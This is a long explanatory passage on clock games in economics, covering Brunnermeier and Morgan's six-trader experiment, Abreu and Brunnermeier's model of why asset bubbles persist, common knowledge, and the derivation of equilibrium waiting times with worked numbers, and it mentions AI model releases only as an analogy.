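# Clock games: deciding when to act on staggered private signals, from asset bubbles to AI releases

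## What is a clock game?

A clock game is a model from game theory, the branch of economics that studies strategic choice, in which each player must decide when to act. Players learn that the right time to act has arrived through private messages, which reach them at different moments. Each player's message starts that player's own clock, and the player then chooses how long to wait. Waiting is beneficial until enough of the others have acted, and harmful after that. Economists built the model to explain how an asset can stay overpriced for a long time even when professional traders know that it is overpriced, and they also had currency crises, uprisings and product launches in mind. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice when they decide when to release a new model, though how far the similarity goes is an open question.

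### Six traders, three places

The version easiest to picture is a laboratory experiment in *Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008). Six traders each hold one unit of an asset. Its price starts at 1 and rises by 2 percent every period, which lasts about half a second. The asset's true value rises with the price at first, then stops growing at a moment that no trader sees, while the price keeps rising. Some time later, each trader gets a message that the price is now above the true value, but the messages arrive at different times and nobody sees anyone else's. A trader can sell once and cannot buy back. The round ends at the third sale. The three sellers get the price at which they sold, and the other three get only the true value, which is the price when the true value stopped growing.

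In the paper's example, this happens at period 130, when the price is about 13.5, and the messages arrive between periods 130 and 180. If the three sales come at periods 150, 160 and 170, the sellers get 20.1, 24.5 and 30.0. Everyone else gets 13.5, including the trader who planned to sell at period 171.

Suppose a trader's message arrives at period 150. She can sell at once for 20.1, or wait ten more periods and sell for 24.5, a gain of 4.4. If the third sale comes before hers, she gets only the true value, here 13.5, and loses 6.6 by waiting. If she knew these figures, she would wait only if she put the chance of being too late below about 40 percent. But she does not know the true value. She can infer from the message only that it stopped growing at some point in the last 50 periods, so it could be anywhere from 7.4 to 20.1. She also cannot tell whether she is the first of the six traders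 to hear or the last.

The table gives the general terms for the parts of this story.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | With the six traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe moment | t0 | The unknown time from which moving is worthwhile; here, when the price passes the true value | Period 130 |
| Private signal | ti | The time at which player i, and only player i, learns that the ripe moment has passed | Period 150 for the trader above |
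| Awareness window | η | The length of time after the ripe moment during which all players receive their signals | 50 periods |
| Waiting time | τ | How long a player delays between receiving the signal and moving | Each trader's choice |
| Slots | K of I players | The number of movers who get the high price before the game ends for everyone | 3 of 6 |
| Critical mass | κ | The share of players whose combined move ends the game; the counterpart of K/I when players are very many | One half |

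Every player knows how long the awareness window is, but not when it opened. Moving before it opens is clearly a mistake. A trader who sold at period 100 would get 7.4, while those who never sold would get 13.5.

The theory relies on the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next instant, given that it has not happened yet. In the experiment, the true value has a 1 percent chance of ceasing to grow in each period, however long it has been growing. A trader also faces a second hazard, the chance that the third sale happens in the next period. At period 150, waiting one more period is worth about 0.40 to her (2 percent of 20.1), and a third sale would cost her 6.6. Waiting therefore makes sense as long as this second hazard is below roughly 6 percent.

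That hazard depends on what the other five plan to do, and their plans depend on hers. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player gains by changing only her own. Brunnermeier and Morgan find that when the traders cannot see each other's sales, there is only one equilibrium in which all six follow the same plan. In it, each trader waits the same fixed time after her own signal and then sells.

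### Moving first, moving last, moving third

A clock game is a type of timing game, a game in which each player's only choice is when to make a single move. Economists usually classify timing games by who does best. In a preemption game, the first mover does best, as in a race between laboratories for a patent. In a war of attrition, the last mover does best, as when two firms are losing money in a market with room for only one and each wants the other to leave first. Brunnermeier and Morgan cite a remark by the game theorists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole that the two kinds of game are the same game with the payoffs reversed.

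A clock game falls between the two. The reward rises with each mover up to the Kth, then drops sharply for everyone after. With six traders and three slots, for example, the best place is third and the worst is any from fourth on. Park and Smith had already analysed games with this reward pattern in 2003, though mostly with players who all have the same information, and the clock game adds private signals.

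Every player therefore has a reason to wait, since the move becomes more valuable with time, and a reason to preempt, which means moving early to avoid being beaten by others. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), the paper on asset bubbles from which the clock game descends, describes the same tension as a mixture of cooperation and competition. A share κ of the traders must sell to burst the bubble, so no small trader can burst it alone. But only a share κ can sell before the crash, so the traders also compete to get out in time.

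### What happens when everyone knows the date

A version of the game without private signals shows what the signals do. All six traders now know that the true value stopped growing at period 130 and that the price will collapse at period 200 if fewer than three of them have sold by then. Each would like to sell at period 200, when the price is 54.6. But if all six try, a random draw decides which three succeed, so each has an even chance of getting 54.6 or 13.5, an average of about 34. A trader who sells one period earlier gets 53.5 for certain, so nobody waits until period 200.

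Everyone can work this out, so 199 becomes the last period that matters, and by the same calculation it is then better to sell at 198. This reasoning repeats, one period earlier each time, until it is within a step or two of period 130, where the price has barely moved from the true value and selling early no longer gains anything. So they all sell almost immediately, even though a long wait would have made three of them much richer and left the other three no worse off.

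This reasoning, from a known last date back to the present, is called backward induction. If traders can move at any instant instead of once a period, even the small remaining gap closes. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Levin 2006), a set of lecture notes on Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, describes the sales unravelling from the final date all the way back to the ripe moment.

People do not always follow backward induction. The standard demonstration is the centipede game, in which two players take turns either grabbing the larger part of a growing pot or letting it grow. Under backward induction, the first player should grab at once, but in experiments people often let the pot grow. A failure to reason far enough ahead could explain this, and it could also explain long waits in markets. The clock game offers a different explanation for those waits, because even players who reason perfectly wait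 in it.

Now suppose the traders receive their signals again, and everyone knows the price can exceed the true value for at most 70 periods. There is still a last date, but the traders can't agree on it. The trader who heard at period 150 knows only that the ripe moment fell between 100 and 150, so she puts the last date between 170 and 220. A trader who heard at 135 puts it between 155 and 205. He is sure the overpricing cannot last beyond 205, but he has to allow for a trader who hears as late as 185 and thinks it might last until 255. That trader would in turn have to allow for one who hears at 235, so there is no period from which all six can start counting back.

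Backward induction still has some force in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. Players' fear that others will act first can shorten the wait, sometimes by a lot, but does not eliminate it.

### Mutual and common knowledge

Clock games rest on the distinction between mutual knowledge and common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A puzzle retold in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows why the difference matters.

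Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own, so both know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice might be clean as far as she knows, in which case Bob would see a clean forehead, so she does not know that Bob knows this. Now their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either can prove that they are. Both say no. Bob would have said yes if he had seen a clean forehead, so Alice works out that hers is muddy, and Bob reasons the same way about his. When their father asks again, both say yes. If he had not made the announcement, they would have kept saying no forever, even though he told them only what each already knew.

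Halpern and Moses point out that the father's statement would not have helped at all if he had made it to each child privately. The signals in a clock game are also private, and they arrive at different times. Halpern and Moses prove that when a fact becomes common knowledge in a group, what each member has observed must change at the same moment, and staggered private messages cannot make that happen. In the six-trader example, everyone has heard by period 180, but the last trader to hear cannot be sure until 230 that all the others have heard. So everyone knows that everyone knows only at 230, and the next level has to wait until 280. In general, as Levin puts it, each further level takes another full awareness window, so common knowledge never arrives.

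Players in a clock game cannot act together because none knows when the others received their signals. Abreu and Brunnermeier call this the synchronization problem. Like the father's announcement, a public event can let players move together, even if it carries no information about value. They call this a synchronizing event. A visible move by one player can have a similar effect. In this literature, herding means that the remaining players move immediately after they see one player move. The AI counterpart would be a release cascade, a run of releases in which each developer brings its own forward because of the one before.

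### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists studied clocks that disagree before economists did. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses were studying networks of computers that coordinate by sending messages, and they built on an older puzzle about two generals. The generals win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Each message has to be confirmed, and so does each confirmation. Halpern and Moses prove that generals who insist on certainty never attack, even if every message gets through.

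Morris (1995), in *Co-operation and Timing*, carried the idea into economics. In his model, a group can do something useful only if all its members work at once, but their clocks start at slightly different times and nobody can see what the others are doing. Suppose there are six players, and working subtracts 1 from a player's payoff but adds 5 if all six are working. A player considering the earliest starting time that anyone uses can assign only a one-in-six probability to having the slowest clock, and so to all the others having already started. One-sixth of 5 is less than 1, so nobody ever starts, even if the clocks differ by only a fraction of a second. Towards the end, Morris sketches a case he considers more realistic, in which conditions are not ripe for work until a random "switching time" and each player learns of the switch after a short delay. The switching time is the ripe moment,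 and the period over which the players learn of it is the awareness window.

Morris's workers have no reason to compete with each other. Dilip Abreu and Brunnermeier added competition in two papers on financial markets. *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (2002) argues that traders who are unsure when their peers will exploit a mispricing put off exploiting it themselves, and the 2003 paper develops this into a theory of bubbles. Morris's workers lose by being out of step, but these traders profit from it at the expense of less sophisticated investors who keep buying.

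Both of those papers assume a very large number of traders, each too small to affect the outcome alone. Brunnermeier and Morgan reduced the number to a handful, which made it possible to test the theory on people in a laboratory. Their working paper, *Clock Games* (September 2004), gave the game its name, and the journal version is *Clock games* (2010).

The examples of clock games extend beyond finance. Brunnermeier and Morgan's earlier draft, *Clock Games* (2006), begins with portable music players. The Diamond Rio led the market early without winning wide acceptance, Apple's iPod later displaced it, and the iPod's imitators gained little. In a currency attack, a speculator who moves too early meets a central bank that raises interest rates, and one who moves too late finds that others have already taken the profit. In slides also titled *Clock Games*, Brunnermeier and Morgan ask whether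 one should lead a revolt against Mobutu, the longtime ruler of Zaire. Mobutu would deal with anyone who moved too soon, and anyone who moved too late would find that someone else had filled the power vacuum. Abreu and Brunnermeier suggest bank runs and investment in research as other possible examples.

These cases fit the model unevenly, as Brunnermeier and Morgan acknowledge. Apple's rivals could see the iPod on sale, though only after a lag, while a trader may not know who has sold. The model also leaves out product quality, the size of a currency attack and how well a revolutionary has organised, because players choose only when to act. Brunnermeier and Morgan present it as a baseline for others to extend when studying one of these situations closely.

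## Why can a bubble last when every professional knows the price is too high?

Professionals often agree that a price is wrong and leave it alone. Abreu and Brunnermeier give the example of Priceline.com, an internet company that sold airline tickets. In April 1999 its market value reached $30 billion, more than that of all the major American airlines together. Economists have two standard reasons for expecting that such a bubble cannot last. One is backward induction from the date by which the bubble has to end. The other is the efficient markets hypothesis, according to which well-informed professionals keep prices close to true value by selling whatever amateurs have made too expensive.

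Earlier theories assumed that something held the professionals back, such as a dislike of risk or a need to get their money back soon. In Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's 1997 model, fund managers avoid betting against a mispricing because it can grow before it corrects, and their clients would withdraw money after the first losses. Abreu and Brunnermeier's 2003 model removes these constraints. Its professionals do not mind risk, can wait forever, and together have the means to end the bubble. The bubble also cannot survive past a certain date. The only obstacle to ending it sooner is that the professionals learn of the overpricing at different times.

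### The assumptions

The price starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, which is higher than the interest rate r, so at time t it is e^(gt). At first the true value grows just as fast, for example because a new technology is making companies more valuable. At the ripe moment t0, the true value falls behind. As in the laboratory version, the chance of this happening in any period, if it has not happened already, is a constant λ. So t0 has an exponential distribution with rate λ and a mean of 1/λ periods.

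After t0 the price goes on growing at g. The symbol β stands for the share of the price that a crash would destroy, and it rises with the age of the bubble, which is the time since t0. In the simplest case the true value grows at the interest rate after t0, and a bubble of age s then has

β(s) = 1 − e^(−(g−r)s).

Behavioural traders, who believe that the fast growth will last, hold the price up by buying what the professionals sell. Abreu and Brunnermeier take this belief as given. Once a share κ of the professionals has sold, the behavioural traders can absorb no more and the price falls to the true value.

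Until that point, the professionals' sales do not affect the price. This is a strong assumption, since a price that fell slightly with every sale would let the professionals infer t0. Abreu and Brunnermeier believe their main results would hold in a model where random noise partly hides the effect of sales, but they do not develop that model.

The professionals learn of the overpricing one after another, at a constant rate, over the awareness window η, so a critical mass knows by t0 + ηκ. From then on, the professionals could correct the price by acting together, and Abreu and Brunnermeier count overpricing as a true bubble only if it lasts past this date. If nobody bursts the bubble, it bursts by itself at age D. This forced end makes a bubble harder to sustain because backward induction can start from it.

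In the model, a professional may sell part of her holding, bet on a fall in the price up to some limit, or buy back in later. Abreu and Brunnermeier prove that in equilibrium she moves in a single step from her largest possible holding to her largest possible bet against the price, and stays there until the crash. Traders who disliked risk would leave gradually, but Abreu and Brunnermeier think that including them would complicate the mathematics without adding much insight.

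### When to sell

Consider a trader who can sell now or a short time Δ later. Let h be the hazard rate of a crash as she sees it. The crash comes in the meantime with probability hΔ, and it would destroy a share β of the price p, so selling now saves her hΔβp on average. But if no crash comes, waiting earns her the growth of the price minus the interest she could have had on the money, which is (g − r)Δp. Both amounts contain Δ and p, which cancel. She should stay in the market as long as

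h < (g − r) / β

and sell when h rises above the right-hand side. Abreu and Brunnermeier call this the sell-out condition.

If the price is growing 2 percent a period faster than money in the bank, and a crash would halve the price, she stays in the market while the chance of a crash is below 4 percent a period. The laboratory trader who heard at period 150 earns no interest, could gain 2 percent by waiting a period, and would lose a third of the price in a crash, so by the same condition her limit is roughly 6 percent.

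The right-hand side falls as the bubble ages, because there is more to lose. The left-hand side depends on what everyone else does.

### How likely is a crash in the next instant?

Suppose every trader waits the same time τ after hearing. The trader who hears at t0 + ηκ completes the critical mass, so the crash comes when she sells, at t0 + ηκ + τ.

Now take a trader who has waited τ periods and finds the bubble still standing. If a critical mass had heard before she did, they would all have sold by now and the price would have crashed. So she must be among the first share κ to hear, and t0 must lie within the ηκ periods before her own signal. The crash is imminent only if t0 lies at the very beginning of that stretch. If every date in it were equally likely, the hazard rate would be 1/(ηκ). In fact the early dates are slightly more likely, because a constant chance of falling behind makes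 an earlier t0 more probable than a later one. Levin derives the exact figure in his notes on the model:

h = λ / (1 − e^(−ληκ)).

The waiting time τ does not appear in this formula. If everyone decided to wait ten periods longer, each trader would face the same hazard rate at the moment she sold, but the bubble would be ten periods older and she would have more to lose. The traders' common waiting time therefore settles at the point where the bubble has become just big enough to make selling worthwhile:

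β(ηκ + τ) = (g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ)) / λ.

### A worked example

Suppose the price grows 2 percentage points per period faster than the interest rate (g − r), and the true value has a 1 percent chance per period (λ) of falling behind the price, so that this happens after 100 periods on average. From that point, t0, the true value grows at the interest rate. The awareness window is 90 periods and the critical mass is one half.

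Half of the traders have heard after 45 periods, so ληκ is 0.45 and 1 − e^(−0.45) is 0.362. The hazard rate at the moment of selling is 0.01 / 0.362, or 2.76 percent per period. The sell-out condition then gives β = 0.02 / 0.0276 = 0.725. A bubble reaches that size at an age of 64.5 periods, when 1 − e^(−0.02s) equals 0.725. Subtracting the 45 periods that the critical mass needs to hear leaves a waiting time of 19.5 periods.

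So each trader holds on for about 19.5 periods after learning that the price is too high. The crash comes about 64.5 periods after the ripe moment and destroys about 72 percent of the price, which by then is 3.6 times the true value. (Traders who hear within 45 periods of time 0 are an exception. They know that t0 cannot lie before time 0, and they all sell at period 64.5.)

If every trader sold on hearing the news, the crash would come at age 45 and destroy 59 percent of the price. A trader then does better by staying in as long as the hazard rate is below g − r divided by the share of the price lost, which is 2 percent divided by 0.59, or about 3.4 percent. The hazard rate is only 2.76 percent, so each trader would gain by holding a little longer than the others, and as a result they all wait. When the true value grows at the interest rate after t0, traders wait whenever λ is smaller than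 g − r.

### Why the undercutting stops

In the example, backward induction shortens the wait, but never below 19.5 periods. Suppose the bubble is forced to end at age 100. A trader who expects nobody else to sell does best to wait 43.4 periods after her signal. But if everyone does this, half of them will have sold by age 88.4, so the crash comes then. The best response to that earlier crash is to wait 34.8 periods, which brings the crash forward again. Repeating the calculation gives waits of 29.0, 25.2 and 22.8 periods, and the waits keep falling toward 19.5 in smaller and smaller steps.

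When everyone knows the date of the ripe moment, undercutting is always profitable, because a trader who sells an instant before the others is certain to get out. With staggered signals, no trader knows how far ahead of the others she is. Each round of undercutting also brings the crash forward to a time when the bubble is smaller, so a trader caught in the crash loses less, while she gains as much as before from each period she stays in. As Abreu and Brunnermeier describe it, the incentive to undercut therefore weakens with each round.

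If the bubble is forced to end early enough, the undercutting doesn't matter. Suppose the bubble cannot last beyond age 60, when it would make up 70 percent of the price. Traders who fear only that date sell 17.0 periods after they learn that the price is too high. By age 60, those who learned in the first 43 periods have sold. They make up 48 percent of all traders, which is less than the critical mass, so their selling does not burst the bubble and nobody has a reason to change her plan. The bubble grows to its maximum size and ends at the forced date, as it would have if no professional had sold.

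Which of the two cases applies depends on whether a bubble of the largest possible size would be big enough to make the traders sell in time. If β̄ is the share of the price that a crash at age D would destroy, the bubble survives to its forced end when

λ / (1 − e^(−ληκ)) ≤ (g − r) / β̄,

and the traders burst it earlier when the left-hand side is larger. In the example, the dividing line is a forced end at age 64.5.

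### What the traders know when the bubble bursts

At t0 + 45 in the example, half of the professionals know that the price is too high, which is enough of them to burst the bubble. But a professional who heard at t0 + 45 could be the first, as far as she knows, so she cannot be sure that half of them have heard until another 45 periods have passed. It therefore takes until t0 + 90 for a critical mass to know that a critical mass knows, and until t0 + 135 to reach the next level. In general, the nth level of mutual knowledge among a critical mass arrives at t0 + nηκ. These levels arrive faster than those for the whole group, but no finite time is enough to reach all of them. Abreu and Brunnermeier prove in their 2002 paper that the mispricing does not become common knowledge among any group with a positive share of the traders.

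The crash at 64.5 comes between the first and second levels. At that point, a critical mass knows that the price is too high, but some of its members don't know that they are part of one.

Only 72 percent of the professionals have heard by then, so in this example the bubble bursts before all of them know the price is too high. If the window η is lengthened to 130 periods and the forced end is late enough, the crash comes at age 156, when every professional has known of the overpricing for at least 26 periods.

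Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) regard it as a paradox that common knowledge is so hard to acquire, and they propose a new definition of common knowledge to resolve it. The result on bubbles does not depend on the definition, because the traders' behaviour follows from the sell-out condition, which involves only the hazard rate, the growth of the price and the size of the loss.

### Why the traders gain from being out of step

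Abreu and Brunnermeier call the traders' lack of synchronization a blessing for the traders themselves. If all the professionals heard at the same time that the price was too high, it would return to the true value immediately. In the worked example, the first half to hear sell at between 1.5 and 3.6 times the true value, and at 2.4 times on average. The crash catches the other half, who are left with the true value, the same as they would have had without a bubble. Averaged over both halves, a professional ends up with about 1.7 times the true value of her shares.

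The behavioural traders pay for this, and their losses are why the no-trade theorems don't apply to the model. Those theorems rule out speculative bubbles when every trader is rational, because rational traders have no reason to bet against each other when one side's gain must be the other's loss. Here the professionals can profit as a group at the behavioural traders' expense.

A trader would have difficulty ending the bubble by announcing publicly that the price is too high, even though a credible announcement could make the overpricing common knowledge. Before she sells, she has no reason to announce it because she is still profiting from the delay. After she has sold and bet on a fall, the other traders have little reason to believe her because, as the 2002 paper points out, anyone with such a bet would like to talk the price down whether or not she had learned anything. A public event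 that nobody controls does not raise this doubt about motives.

### A mispricing that does not grow

In the bubble model, traders wait because the price keeps rising. Abreu and Brunnermeier's 2002 paper shows that the same delay can arise when the mispricing stays the same size. At a random moment, the true value jumps up or down by a fraction β, with equal probability. The behavioural traders do not notice and keep the price on its old path. The professionals learn of the jump one after another, as before, and a critical mass of them must trade on it before the price leaves that path.

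Professionals wait in this model because they incur a holding cost c in every period that they have a position open. To bet against an overpriced share, a professional has to borrow it and sell it, intending to buy it back for less later. She pays a fee for the loan, has to leave money in an account that earns little, and bears the risk of having too much of her wealth in one trade. She would therefore like to trade just before the correction, and she trades when hβ reaches c.

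The model also allows for the behavioural traders gradually losing confidence. The critical mass starts at κ0 and shrinks steadily to zero over D periods, so the correction comes by then even if no professional acts. Each professional waits

τ = D − ((D + ηκ0) / (ληκ0)) × ln(c / (c − λβ)).

With the same λ and η as before, κ0 at one half, D at 200 and a holding cost of 1 percent of the price per period, a mispricing of 20 percent lasts about 101 periods and one of 30 percent lasts about 41. The larger mispricing ends sooner because a trader who misses the correction gives up more profit. Abreu and Brunnermeier conclude that true value anchors prices, which can stay a moderate distance from it for a long time but cannot stay far away. If the holding cost is low enough relative to its size, the professionals trade as soon as they learn of the mispricing.

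Holding costs are usually higher for someone betting that a share will fall than for someone buying a cheap one, so the model implies that overpricing should last longer than underpricing, though this has to be checked against market data.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

Many games in which people must act together have several equilibria, since each player will act if she expects the others to and not otherwise. The bubble model has only one, in which everyone waits the same length of time. For the case where the traders burst the bubble, Abreu and Brunnermeier prove this by comparing the trader who waits the shortest time with the trader who waits the longest. At the moment of selling, both know that t0 lies within the ηκ periods before their own signal. Those who heard around the same time as the impatient trader wait at least as long as he does, which spreads out their sales after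 his and makes a crash just after his sale less likely. Those who heard around the same time as the patient trader wait no longer than she does, which makes a crash just after her sale more likely, and she also faces a bigger bubble. If he is right to sell when he does, she should have sold sooner, so their waiting times cannot differ.

The traders also cannot coordinate on a calendar date. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's example, everyone who has heard that the price is too high plans to sell on Friday, 13 April 2001. There could then be too many sellers for all of them to get the high price, so each would prefer to sell slightly earlier. The plan unravels for the same reason that a bubble with a known end date does. A public event that surprises the traders gives them no time to sell ahead of each other.

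Abreu and Brunnermeier prove uniqueness only among equilibria in which a trader who sells believes that everyone who heard before her has also sold. They suspect that this belief would hold in any equilibrium, but say they have not been able to prove it.

The table shows how the results of the worked example change as the awareness window changes and all else stays fixed. These results hold only if the forced end comes late enough not to affect them.

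| Awareness window η | Wait after the signal τ | Age of the bubble at the crash | Share of the price destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 periods | 0.1 periods | 4.6 periods | 9% |
| 45 periods | 3.3 periods | 25.8 periods | 40% |
| 90 periods | 19.5 periods | 64.5 periods | 72% |
| 130 periods | 91.1 periods | 156.1 periods | 96% |

The bubble shrinks to nothing as the signals become simultaneous. If the signals are spread over 90 periods instead of 45, each trader waits six times as long, because a longer window lowers the hazard rate and lets the bubble grow bigger before anyone wants to sell. Beyond a window of about 139 periods, the hazard rate at the moment of selling never reaches 2 percent, so the traders never burst the bubble, however large it grows, and it lasts until the forced end.

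The size of the critical mass, κ, has the same effect as η, because the formula for the bubble's final size contains them only as a product. A faster-growing bubble also gets bigger before it bursts.

### Why global games do not apply

Economists already had a method, the theory of global games, for finding a single equilibrium in games where players must act together. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced it in 1993. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain it with two players deciding whether to invest. Staying out pays nothing. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, where θ measures how good conditions are. If both players know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does.

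Now suppose each player sees θ only through a private signal with a small random error. A player whose signal is below 0 stays out whatever the other does. A player whose signal is just above 0 sees a nearly even chance that the other's signal is below 0, in which case she would be investing alone, so she stays out too. Repeating this argument rules out investing at higher and higher signals, up to one half. A matching argument that starts from 1 and works down shows that players invest at every signal above one half. A player with a signal of exactly one half thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, so her expected gain from investing is θ minus one half, which is zero. Both players therefore invest if their signal is above one half and stay out if it is below, however small the errors are.

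The clock game looks like a natural candidate for this method. Morris (2014), in *Coordination, timing and common knowledge*, argues that when players cannot all move at once, coordination is affected in much the same way as it is by imperfect information in games where they move only once. However, the method relies on strategic complementarity, which means that each player gains more from an action when more of the others take it. According to *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, later work that extended the result to many players and many actions also assumed this property. Morris's example of workers has it, since working is worthwhile only if everyone works.

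The traders in the bubble model do not have it, for two reasons. Only a share κ of them can get out before the crash, so they compete to be in that share. They also learn from the bubble's survival. Abreu and Brunnermeier illustrate this learning with a comparison that is easy to restate using the numbers from the worked example.

Suppose a trader heard 30 periods ago that the price is too high. In the first case, all the others sell as soon as they hear. She can infer from the bubble's survival that fewer than half of them have heard, and the chance of a crash in the next period is about 7 percent. In the second case, the others have held back so far, and everyone who has heard is about to sell. She can now infer nothing from the bubble's survival, and t0 might be as much as 120 periods ago. The chance that half of them have heard, and that the price will crash at once, is about 89 percent.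 At no time have more of the others sold in the second case than in the first, yet her reason to sell now is much stronger, which is the opposite of what strategic complementarity would require.

Small differences in information also have different effects in the two theories. In a global game, players who share exactly the same information can have several equilibria, and adding even a tiny private error to their signals leaves only one. The bubble model has a single equilibrium, with no bubble, even when everyone learns of the mispricing at the same moment. A small spread in the timing of the signals adds only a small bubble.

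## How long does each player wait when there are only a few?

The bubble model has so many traders that exactly half of them have always heard 45 periods into a 90-period awareness window. With only six traders, each hearing at her own random moment in the window, the third to hear does so after about 39 periods on average. But she hears within 20 periods in about one round in eight, and after more than 60 in one round in ten. A trader in a small group therefore has to allow for random variation in when the messages arrive, as well as for not knowing when the window opened.

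Brunnermeier and Morgan solve the game for any number of players I and any smaller number of slots K. The payoffs are the same as in the six-trader example: a player who moves at time t while a slot is still free gets e^(gt), and everyone else gets e^(g·t0), the price at the ripe moment. No player sees the others move.

### A waiting time is a bid

A player who can't see the others' moves learns only that the round is still going while she waits. Her plan matters only as long as that is true, so she loses nothing by fixing it when her message arrives. She might as well give an auctioneer a sealed bid with the price at which she will sell. With six traders, the auctioneer pays the three lowest bidders the prices they named and gives the other three the true value.

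In the earlier example, the traders who sold at periods 150, 160 and 170 in effect bid 20.1, 24.5 and 30.0, and won. The trader who planned to sell at period 171 bid 30.6 and received 13.5.

Economists call this a reverse first-price auction. It is "reverse" because the bidders are selling and the lowest bids win, as when builders compete for a city contract, and "first-price" because each winner gets what she asked for. But a trader who loses still gets the true value, which nobody knows until the round is over, whereas a builder who loses gets nothing from the city. A trader also cannot bid less than the price at the moment she gets her signal, because the price has already risen past any lower bid.

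Brunnermeier and Morgan use this equivalence because economists already know how to solve auctions. A trader who raises her bid by one period's growth gets 2 percent more if she still wins. She loses her slot by raising it only if the third-lowest of the other five bids lies between her old bid and her new one, so she should estimate her possible loss using the true value she would expect in that case alone. If all six traders follow the same plan, then in that case two of the other five heard before her, one heard at about the same time and two heard after. The ripe moment is then probably near the middle of the 90 periods before her message, about 48 periods back on average.

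*Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments* reports that subjects sold sooner when they decided as the price rose than when they chose a selling time in advance. In theory, the two procedures should give the same selling times.

### Why everyone waits the same length of time

Suppose the other five traders all wait the same time τ after getting their messages, and the sixth has just waited that long herself. She misses the high price if three of the others sell before she does. Since they all wait τ, the third of them will sell in the next instant only if he got his message at almost the same moment as she did. The round is still going, so she also knows that at most two of them got their messages before her. The problem therefore no longer depends on τ, and she only has to work out the order in which the messages arrived.

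A trader's own message is her only evidence of when the ripe moment came, which must have been within the 90 periods before the message. As in the bubble model, earlier dates are more likely, and a ripe moment 90 periods ago is about 2.5 times as likely as one that has just happened. These odds are the same whether she hears at period 150 or at period 1,500. Her possible gain and loss from waiting, as percentages of the price, are also the same. The right wait, τ, is therefore the same in both cases.

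Only one common wait, τ, can be optimal for every trader. As in the bubble model, a longer one would leave the hazard rate unchanged but give each trader more to lose.

Following the plan must also be each player's best choice when everyone else follows it. In their 2006 draft, Brunnermeier and Morgan prove that the cost of waiting rises the longer a player waits after her message. She therefore cannot gain by selling earlier or later than the others, whether by a little or a lot. A player who has not yet received her message faces a lower hazard rate than one who has, so she has no reason to sell before it comes.

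The equation for the best bid also has solutions in which the wait depends on the date of the message. In some of them, the wait shrinks as messages come later, until players would have to sell before receiving theirs. In the rest, it grows without limit. Brunnermeier and Morgan rule out endless waiting by assuming that the round ends at a fixed time after the ripe moment even if nobody has sold. In the experiment this is 200 periods, long enough that it has no other effect on the theory. Without such an end, there would be a second equilibrium in which nobody ever sells, because a player who expects the others to wait forever has no reason to sell either.

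The result covers only equilibria in which all players follow the same plan, and Brunnermeier and Morgan do not rule out others in which some players are systematically quicker than the rest. The calculation also assumes that the ripe moment could be as much as a full window before the message. A trader who hears at period 40 knows that the ripe moment was at most 40 periods ago, so she has less to fear and some reason to wait longer. With the experiment's numbers, this applies to about a third of all messages, those that arrive before period 90.

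### The formula

The waiting time follows from the sell-out condition of the bubble model. The traders here earn no interest, so with h again standing for the hazard rate, the condition at the moment of selling is

h × (average share of the price lost) = g.

The average is new because with six traders, unlike in the bubble model, a trader caught by the crash just as she was about to sell can't work out exactly how old the bubble was.

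Both factors on the left-hand side need a function that Brunnermeier and Morgan write as Φ, the Kummer function, named after the mathematician Ernst Kummer. It is an infinite sum:

Φ(K, I, x) = 1 + (K/I)·x + [K(K+1) / (I(I+1))]·x²/2! + [K(K+1)(K+2) / (I(I+1)(I+2))]·x³/3! + …

Each term adds a factor to the top and bottom of the fraction. If every fraction were 1, the sum would be e^x, but here the fractions are smaller than 1 and keep shrinking.

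The function also has a meaning in the game. Let u be the fraction of the awareness window that has passed when the Kth of the other players hears. Then Φ(K, I, x) is the average value of e^(xu) over all the ways in which the messages could fall. The formula for the waiting time uses it at two values of x:

A = Φ(K, I, ηλ) and B = Φ(K, I, η(λ−g)).

The hazard rate at the moment of selling is λA/(A−1). If the round ends at that moment, the true value is on average a fraction B/A of what the price was when the trader heard. While she waits, the price goes on rising at rate g and the true value stands still, so after τ periods the fraction has fallen to e^(−gτ)·B/A. Putting these into the condition gives

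[λA / (A−1)] × (1 − e^(−gτ)·B/A) = g,

and solving for τ gives the result in Brunnermeier and Morgan's paper, where log is the natural logarithm:

τ = (1/g) log[ λB / (g − (g−λ)A) ].

If λ equals g, the expression in the square brackets is 1 and the waiting time is zero. Players wait only if λ is smaller than g, which is also the condition in the bubble model.

Now take the six traders and three slots of the experiment, where g is 2 percent and λ is 1 percent, with a window of 90 periods. Then ηλ is 0.9 and η(λ−g) is −0.9. The first sum is

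A = 1 + 0.4500 + 0.1157 + 0.0217 + 0.0033 + 0.0004 + … = 1.591.

The second has the same terms with alternating signs, so B = 1 − 0.4500 + 0.1157 − 0.0217 + … = 0.647. The waiting time is

τ = 50 × log(0.00647 / 0.00409) = 50 × 0.459 = 22.9 periods.

So each trader waits about 23 periods to sell after learning that the price is too high. In the experiment that would be about 11 seconds, during which the price would rise by 58 percent.

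Under the condition behind the formula, she waits as long as the price growth exceeds the expected loss from waiting. The price grows by 2 percent per period, and the hazard rate is 2.69 percent. If everyone sold on hearing, a trader who was too late would lose 59 percent of the price on average, so waiting would cost her 2.69 percent of 59 percent, or 1.6 percent, per period. If everyone waited 10 periods, the cost would be 1.8 percent. It reaches 2 percent when everyone waits 22.9 periods, by which time the average loss is 74 percent of the price.

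### Longer windows, more slots, more players

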